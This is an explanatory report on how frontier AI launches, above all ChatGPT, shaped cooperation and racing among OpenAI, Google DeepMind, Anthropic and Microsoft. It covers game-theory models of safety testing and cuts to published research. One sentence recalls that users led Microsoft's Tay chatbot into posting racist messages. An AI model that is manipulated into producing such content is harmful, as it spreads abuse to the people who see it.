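# Effects of frontier AI product launches on coordination among AI developers

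## What is a launch, and what counts as coordination among AI developers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These developers compete for customers, staff and computing power. They also share an interest in avoiding accidents that would hurt all of them, and at times they have exchanged safety research, tested one another's models and discussed limits on the pace of development. On one account, product launches disrupt this cooperation because when a company releases a powerful system to the public, rivals that had been discussing safety together start competing for a market.

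Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this line and calls ChatGPT's release perhaps the biggest setback to cooperative AI development.

Mallaby's line is about incentives. It doesn't show whether companies acted on them, or whether they had much cooperation to lose. Mallaby also ties the change to the public's embrace of the product rather than to its release, which is consistent with some launches going largely unnoticed and changing nothing.

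### Training, internal use, announcement and launch

A new model's arrival usually involves four events, which can be months apart, though coverage often treats them as one. The developer trains the model by running the large computation that produces it. Staff may then start using it for their own work, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls internal deployment and defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. At some point the company announces the model and describes what it can do. A launch happens only when people outside the company can use the system.

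Some models are released to the public late or not at all. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, so an announcement without a public product changed how a government treated every developer. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had launched.

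Training, internal use, announcement and launch affect rivals differently. Training uses chips and engineers that a competitor might have wanted. Internal use can speed up the developer's research, so that its next model arrives sooner. An announcement shows competitors what is possible. Only a launch brings in customers and revenue and lets rivals examine the product. A company that speeds up because of a rumour about another company's internal model is racing, but not in response to a launch.

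Outsiders see much more of public launches than of internal deployments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system in public use generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while a system in internal use generates none of these unless the company chooses to disclose them. This skews the record towards launches. When a rival speeds up, observers will tend to attribute it to a product they saw rather than to an internal model. Stix and colleagues add that companies may cut back external releases for competitive gain, keeping their best systems to automate their own research. If they do, the race could be moving very fast in a year with few launches, and anyone judging its speed by the number of launches would wrongly conclude that it had slowed.

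### Kinds of release

Launches also differ in how much access they give to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud and downloadable to fully open.

In a limited release, the developer chooses the users, perhaps a few dozen security firms. A staged release starts the same way and then widens. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that starting with a small group gives the developer time to find problems, and that a flaw does less damage if it appears while few people have access than if it appears once everyone does.

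Much commercial access runs through a paid interface, or API. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, while the model stays on those servers. This general approach is called structured access in the policy literature, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its appeal: the developer can enforce rules on use, monitor what customers do and revoke their access. A developer that releases a model's weights loses these controls. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall the old one.

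Different kinds of launch affect competitors differently. A limited release may show that a capability exists without taking any of their customers. A free chatbot with a huge audience shows that there is a market. When a developer releases open weights, competitors can build on a working model, which might relieve the pressure on a company that is behind and increase it on a company that sells something similar. "The effect of launches" is therefore an average over different kinds of launch, and the claim about ChatGPT concerns only hosted products open to the general public.

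### What coordination asks of a company

Coordination here means that developers adjust their conduct to one another for a shared aim, which they can do while still competing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts companies as cooperating if each maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if they compete hard on everything else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for shared limits on AI capability and also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

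Private talks require the least commitment of any form of coordination. Executives or safety staff discuss their concerns without signing anything, and either side can end the talks. Because the talks leave little record, it is hard to tell later whether they stopped.

Sharing research is riskier, because competitors can use it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes two separate practices in this category: exchanging safety methods and disclosing incidents and near-misses. Even measurements can be sensitive. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text, he conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

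Under common standards, a company accepts minimum requirements that others can hold it to, such as an agreed set of tests before release. Testing each other's models goes further, since each company lets a rival look for faults and perhaps publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, each running its own internal tests on the other's models. Felstead sees a shortcoming in the exercise, which covered only models already available to the public. This limit also means that the cooperation depended on earlier launches.

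Agreed limits on speed are the most demanding form of coordination, because a company gives up the thing it competes on. They also carry legal risk. Felstead explains that under US antitrust law, courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing the benefits, and a contract to pause development together could look like such an agreement. A company that independently decides to pause runs little risk, and a pause required by law is not a violation. This distinction may matter for the proposal Pachocki made in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which labs would each adopt "common limits" and individually commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's figures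 too. The labs are sharing this research to support a speed limit that does not yet exist. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The ranking is rough, since a strict standard can demand more than a friendly one-off test. But using it helps avoid treating coordination as one quantity that rises or falls. A company might publish less after a launch because it has commercial secrets to protect, yet still report incidents to other labs as before. A launch might also end any chance of an agreed slowdown but make cross-testing easier, because rivals can now access the model.

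### The prisoner's dilemma

Companies that all want more safety testing can still fail to do it. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the example below, developers A and B each have a new model and can either test it fully or release it early. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first.

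| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing early, since it reaches customers first. If B releases early, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing early. So A releases early, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had tested fully.

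With these numbers, trust alone would not lead A to test. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing is worth 3*p* to A, while releasing early is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more. But suppose customers or courts punish a company that rushes while its rival takes care, so that the 4s become 2s. Releasing early is then worth *p* + 1, and testing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that the prospects for cooperation depend on both the payoffs and each side's confidence in the other. A launch could change either. With the reduced payoffs, if B's surprise release lowered A's estimate of *p* from 0.7 to 0.4, A would switch from testing to rushing, even though A's own model had not changed.

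Restraint can be stable even with the payoffs in the first table if the game is repeated, because a company that releases early gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by never testing fully again. That threat works only if the rival can tell that the company released early. Askell and colleagues warn that it may not be clear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a game played once.

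Developers' employees now describe their position in similar terms. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if the need arises. The statement, reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This pressure concerns the automation of AI research, most of which happens inside the companies, so it would exist to some degree even if nobody launched anything.

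### Evidence, and the missing comparison

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread. Companies prepare products for months, so two launches in one week may be a coincidence. If a company moved its date forward after a rival's launch, that is much stronger evidence that it was reacting. Testing time, the gap between a finished model and its release, is more relevant to the dilemma, although it can also shrink because the tests got faster. A fall in published research may indicate less sharing. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a written safety commitment and date the change, but the company's stated reason may not be the real one. Joint projects show that some cooperation exists, but not how much there would have been without the launches.

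Insiders' accounts are the best source of evidence about motive. Five months after the events Mallaby describes, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". The remark is good evidence of how the situation felt to the head of one company, but much weaker evidence of what that company would have done if ChatGPT had failed.

Showing that a launch caused a change is the hard part, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the launch, which nobody can observe. Other things, such as investment, also tend to change at the same time. In July 2026, Axios described the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and companies with that much at stake would feel pressure to hurry with or without any particular product. Yet some of the money came because launches had shown that people would pay. Only the investment that a launch attracted counts as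 part of its effect, but a company's accounts don't separate it from investment that would have come anyway.

Technical progress raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Faster releases after that date could reflect fiercer rivalry or a better method that every lab adopted.

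Politics can also make it look as if launches brought developers together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published similar calls for regulation within five weeks. During those weeks, Washington intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. A claim that launches brought the three together would need evidence that the government's actions were not enough to explain it.

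Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. If so, ChatGPT affected when the race began and perhaps how intense it became, but not whether it happened. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, doubts that competition with China explains much, and puts more weight on the choices of Altman and Elon Musk. The review also mentions that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. On that account, rivalry was already prompting launches before ChatGPT increased it.

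The closest substitute for the missing comparison is a company's plan from before a launch, compared with what the company did in the weeks after it. Such plans seldom become public. When they do, the size of the change matters as much as whether there was one. Releasing a product three months earlier than planned is a different effect from entering a market the company had meant to stay out of.

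## How far did AI developers cooperate before ChatGPT?

The most ambitious attempt to prevent a race between AI developers failed in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, for reasons unrelated to any product launch. Hassabis had hoped for only one serious project, known as a "singleton" scenario. According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby, one lab would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on behalf of humanity and release it only after making sure that it was safe. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

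### One lab for everyone

According to passages from Mallaby's book in the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis pictured a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico. The idea "bubbled up in conversation periodically", so it was closer to a hope than to a plan that other developers had accepted.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Musk had tried to buy it. During the sale, Hassabis negotiated for a committee to oversee the safety and ethics of DeepMind's AI. He gave Musk a seat on it to avoid hard feelings, according to a second review of Mallaby's book, *Book review* on the Substack newsletter Millicosm. The committee met at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where he and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. In December 2015 both men were among the backers of a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that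 to believers in the singleton this "represented the Fall", and that Hassabis thought his guests had used what they heard "to double-cross him".

The account of a double-cross is Hassabis's side of the story. Mallaby interviewed him for more than thirty hours, though he also drew on rivals such as the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Emails from the time, made public mainly through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, suggest a different account. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong post, puts them in order. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". On 24 June Musk agreed to a fuller outline with a five-person governing board. None of these emails mentions the SpaceX meeting. If the meeting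 took place after June, Musk was already discussing a rival project when he arrived. He would then have behaved worse than Mallaby's passage implies, but he would not have got the idea at the meeting.

OpenAI's founders had never joined Hassabis's project, DeepMind, so starting OpenAI did not end a joint effort. Both camps imagined a well-meaning group reaching AGI first, but they disagreed about whom to trust with it. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a September 2017 email objecting to Musk's own demands for control, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

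Later accounts of OpenAI's founding deserve less weight than the emails, although the parties to a bitter lawsuit chose which emails to put forward. At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to an argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to TechYes' *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026), both Musk and Altman testified that OpenAI was meant to keep powerful AI away from the wrong owners. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in 2025, covered in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, but he joined years after the founding and cited the leaked emails in support. The trial didn't settle why OpenAI was founded. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge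 dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Competition for staff began the day OpenAI was publicly announced, 11 December 2015. That day Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war over this". The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Altman used the language of war about DeepMind more than seven years before Hassabis's remark about wartime, and before either company had a chatbot to sell.

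### Promises on paper

Over the next three years developers made several public commitments to cooperate. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for discussing good practice with academics and civil society groups. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017. The founding tenets committed members to open research and a cooperative culture among AI scientists. Competitors could meet through the Partnership, but it had no power to delay releases.

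The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017 that produced 23 principles for AI. The fifth, on race avoidance, is reproduced in a California legislative resolution on LegiScan and reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Hassabis and Sutskever both signed. This was the most direct promise of the period not to race, but it didn't define corner-cutting and left signatories to judge their own compliance. Askell and colleagues call such commitments "admittedly still abstract". When the Future of Life Institute (2017) opened the principle for discussion that August, it raised the concern that companies might have to reveal trade secrets in order to cooperate.

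In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the last stages of AGI development, with too little time left for safety work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

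Keeping this promise would be expensive for OpenAI, because it would be helping a rival reach AGI first. In a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received reduced payouts or none. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to success, and no other leading developer made a matching promise in public. The clause also applied only to the last stage before AGI, not to ordinary products, so the launch of ChatGPT didn't break it. And in the same charter OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which is hard to do without racing if others are close.

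OpenAI's promise to step aside outlived ChatGPT's launch, at least on paper. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, still cites it. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles. The list leaves out stepping aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

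### Open research and GPT-2

In these years, developers shared their work mostly by publishing it. OpenAI built its GPT language models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its "parkour" work, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that active research collaboration in AI was "fairly limited in quantity, scale, and scope", but that the field's openness had led to much more implicit collaboration.

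The motives for openness were mixed. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, warned Musk that by publishing its research, a lab too poor to compete with Google might be helping Google "for free". OpenAI also predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. So OpenAI would probably have published less in the 2020s than in the 2010s even if ChatGPT had flopped.

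From the start, OpenAI's founders had considered restricting releases. In October 2015, Altman suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releases, according to a list of trial exhibits on TechYes (2026). A month later, in an email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

GPT-2 was the first prominent case of a developer delaying a model's full release out of caution. The model could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. When the company announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Before the full release, it gave a few research partners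 access so that they could study the risks.

Some other groups took a similar approach. Askell and colleagues mention the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which did so with Grover, a family of models for writing and detecting fake news. In a review six months after the announcement, OpenAI also named Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. It reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. None of these groups had yet released a full-size copy, but two researchers at Brown University released one within days.

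This was informal coordination, since groups that could have published held off, and some had talked to OpenAI about it. But it lasted only about six months, and because GPT-2 had no paying customers, groups that waited gave up some attention but no revenue. The groups that held off were also not OpenAI's main rivals.

### The diagnosis from inside OpenAI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they published their paper in July 2019. They treated cooperation on safety as something the industry still had to build, and asked what would lead companies to cooperate.

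In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues argue that all of these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and often the developer can't either. An unsafe system may hurt many people who never bought it. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can relocate to escape them. If being first is also very profitable, companies can end up in a prisoner's dilemma over how much to test. Drug companies gain from speed too, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation and liability stop them from cutting safety below an acceptable level.

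The argument depends on an advantage to going first, which the paper acknowledges may not exist. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and get a better view of the market, and in some industries they do better than the leader. The paper therefore analyzes the more pessimistic cases.

Askell and colleagues then work out when a company would choose to be careful anyway. In the earlier example of two developers, let *a* be A's payoff when both test fully, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does, and *d* when neither does. If A thinks that B will test with probability *p*, A does better by testing when

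*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

As long as *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, this means *p* must be above (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). With the reduced payoffs from that example (3, 0, 2 and 1), the threshold is one half. The paper lists five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, which means a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs so that less trust is enough, as in this table, where the numbers are again invented.

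| Condition | What changes for A | Example | Trust A now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Rushing past a careful rival pays less | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worse | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

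A developer that thought its rival had a 0.4 chance of testing would rush under the original payoffs but test after any one of these changes. Gains and losses of trust can also reinforce themselves, because a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival reason to trust it less.

Cooperation is harder among close competitors because each gains more by pulling ahead. In the late 2010s, Google appeared to be well ahead of other AI developers. Karpathy told Musk in January 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the next institutions. Musk concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Askell and colleagues note that a developer with a large lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. If Google's managers saw the field as Musk did, they had less reason to rush.

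The paper proposes four remedies. Companies should correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict and do research together on problems they share. They should open more of their development to outside scrutiny, so that rivals can see whether they are keeping to the norms. Companies and governments should also add rewards and penalties, which might include early access to new computing hardware for companies that behave well.

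Experience in two older industries suggests that penalties matter. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects plants, and a government regulator monitors the scheme and can impose sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked that backing and has a weaker reputation. The Partnership on AI, the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter had no inspections or sanctions.

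### LaMDA and the 2022 guidelines

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, but withheld it from the public over concerns about safety and accuracy. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed unsuccessfully for a release and left that year to found Character.AI, which released its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations. Anthropic had also decided not to release its chatbot, Claude. According to Rosa Del Mar's summary, Mallaby attributes the reluctance at DeepMind and Anthropic to worries about toxic and invented answers.

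According to the same summary, rivals regarded ChatGPT's release as opportunistic and unfair. People tend to feel that way when someone has broken a norm, so developers may have had a tacit understanding. But there is no record of an agreement, and Google had its own reasons to wait. Because it sells advertising beside search results, it had more to lose than a start-up from a product that makes things up. The risks of releasing a chatbot were also known from Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post racist messages. The next month Musk cited it as an example of how quickly AI "can turn incredibly negative". Google also didn't make its restraint conditional on anyone else's. It still held LaMDA back even though OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, since 2020.

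The clearest coordination between direct competitors came almost six months before ChatGPT. On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models through APIs, published joint recommendations for deploying them. The companies advised developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, evaluate models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses and disclose what they learned about safety. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft added statements of support. The recommendations were not binding and set no minimum period of testing. Still, the three competitors had agreed on a common standard based on their experience of serving customers, and they would have had much less experience to compare if they had not launched products.

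### Agreement, parallel caution or no market?

Before ChatGPT, developers talked to one another, shared a great deal of research and produced one modest common standard, but they had nothing close to an agreed limit on speed. Their restraint over chatbots looks mostly like the result of several companies facing similar risks and separately deciding to wait. Such restraint can end when one company changes its mind about the risk or the reward, without anyone breaking a promise.

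For most of this period, the commercial reward looked small. In the March 2019 draft, OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to decide how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. Its early restraint is therefore weak evidence that it was willing to give up sales. In the same draft, however, OpenAI expected to raise many billions of dollars for computing and staff. Musk had told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Investors on that scale were likely to want products eventually, so commercial pressure was building years before anyone knew how much the public would like a chatbot.

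Image generators offer a rough test of developers' caution, because they attracted eager users a few months before ChatGPT did. In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, but limited access through a waiting list. Google announced a similar system, Imagen, in May without releasing it. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Five weeks later OpenAI dropped its waiting list, saying that improvements to its safety systems had made this possible, while Google kept Imagen out of general release. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was reacting to Stability AI, and Google's choice shows that a rival's launch didn't force every developer to follow. But Stability AI's release gave the public a comparable image generator regardless of what the larger labs decided.

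## What did the launch of ChatGPT change?

A rumour about a competitor led OpenAI to release ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than three months before the date it had considered for a chatbot. By the end of April 2023, Google had released its own chatbot, restricted what its researchers could publish and announced a merger of its two AI laboratories, and Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine and committed billions more dollars to OpenAI. Some of these changes were already under way when ChatGPT launched, so the order of events doesn't show that it caused them all.

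### Two weeks to ship

The technology behind ChatGPT wasn't new. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and software developers had been paying for months to use models from that series.

Some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, the company's next large model, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). But in mid-November 2022, they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, an instruction one person recalled as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

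Mallaby reports that the rumour was false, but the Reuters account suggests that it was half true. Anthropic did have a rival product, as OpenAI believed, but was not about to release it. It had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and was holding it back to do safety research. If the two companies had been discussing their release plans, OpenAI might have kept to its March release date, although sharing such plans can raise antitrust problems for competitors.

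OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT but didn't expect much from it. The company called it a "low-key research preview" and worried that it would be a dud, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to an Atlantic article quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023). The same passage describes a staff betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million in five days. So OpenAI was racing a rival before it knew that there was a large market to win.

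OpenAI's board had no say in the timing of the launch. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was a director when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, 2024). She repeated this in testimony at the Musk trial (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge.

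Neither witness was neutral. Toner had voted to fire Altman in 2023, and Musk's lawyers represented Zilis. But Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the firing, didn't dispute Toner's account of the launch in the 2024 response that Bloomberg quoted. He said that he was disappointed she kept revisiting these issues, and that an independent review had found the firing wasn't about product safety or the pace of development.

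Under the bylaws Altman proposed in 2015, the board would have had a veto over dangerous releases. OpenAI may not have considered ChatGPT dangerous, since its customers already had similar models. Even so, the directors had no chance to ask how competitors would react.

### Google releases what it had held back

Google first explained to staff why it was waiting. In mid-December 2022, CNBC reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, had told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation. On 21 December, The New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had redirected several teams towards AI products. Pichai later said he hadn't issued a code red himself.

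Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the language model that Google had kept from the public since 2021. It still made things up, and in a promotional clip it gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. On 8 February, the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion. Investors may have been reacting to a careless launch, or may have concluded that Google was behind.

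Google's response to ChatGPT provides something close to a before-and-after comparison, which is usually missing. In December 2022 Google's leaders gave their staff reasons to wait before releasing a chatbot, and within two months they announced a launch. LaMDA and its faults had changed little in that time, so competition is the most likely explanation. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, since Pichai had told staff in December that the company had a lot planned for that year. But Google's leaders would have had little reason to defend their caution in December if they already planned to abandon it in February.

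### Microsoft was already committed

ChatGPT influenced Microsoft's moves less than their dates suggest. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and The Philadelphia Inquirer names its chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the technology leaders who helped fund ChatGPT's release. In October 2022, before OpenAI had heard the rumour about Anthropic, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment on 23 January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. ChatGPT's success may have raised the price or helped to close the deal, but the negotiations began before its launch.

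The same goes for the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, wrote that month that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next GPT model the previous summer. The two companies revealed in March that this model was GPT-4. Microsoft was therefore working on an AI search engine well before ChatGPT came out, though ChatGPT may have affected the launch date.

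Nadella was open about wanting to provoke Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told The Verge on the day of the Bing launch, as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*. According to Rosa Del Mar's summary, Mallaby thinks that this kind of public celebration increased the hostility and turned the competition into a "bare-knuckle fight". If so, part of the bitterness came from how Microsoft behaved after the launch rather than from the product itself.

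### Wartime at DeepMind

Hassabis's full remark about wartime was "This is wartime. OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn." 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* (2026) dates it to the end of April 2023. But when Mallaby retold the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he placed it "right after the ChatGPT announcement", when the chatbot was going viral.

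By late April, Microsoft had launched its Bing chatbot and taunted Google, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Google had announced that it would merge its two AI labs. Hassabis was describing five months of escalation, in which his own company had taken part. His remark doesn't show how much of that escalation he would have blamed on ChatGPT alone.

The merger, announced on 20 April, combined DeepMind in London with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. Mallaby told the Council that Pichai ordered it "immediately", though the announcement came nearly five months after ChatGPT's release. The merger was difficult because the two groups had competed for years, worked eight time zones apart and, in Mallaby's telling, didn't like each other. The Decoder relayed insiders' accounts that Hassabis had considered leaving Google before the merger and was "deeply frustrated" by it and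 by the focus on commercial products.

Hassabis has given two reasons for the merger. He called 2023 a wake-up call, Fortune (2026) reported, and he also said that even Google didn't have enough computing power to support two separate efforts. That shortage would have got worse as models grew, even without ChatGPT. Google might therefore have merged the labs eventually, but the sense of emergency probably made managers willing to accept the disruption sooner. Hassabis later credited the merger with speeding up the lab's work, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

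### Less published research

The effect on openness is easier to trace, because a senior manager gave a reason for it at the time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told Google's researchers in February that they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. He explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI had indeed built its GPT models on Google's transformer. It had done so before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but the launch showed Google how much a competitor could gain from its published research.

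DeepMind also cut back on exploratory research under Hassabis and stopped publishing important work that competitors could copy, according to 24/7 Wall St. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocked security research. If the employee was right, competition had begun to affect research that would have helped a rival make its product safer.

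OpenAI became more secretive too. The long *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model on 14 March 2023, only outlines the training. OpenAI first trained the model to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then refined it with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, and further details about the data and method. It had published most of this information for GPT-3 in 2020. To explain the omissions, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge the day after the release that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition.

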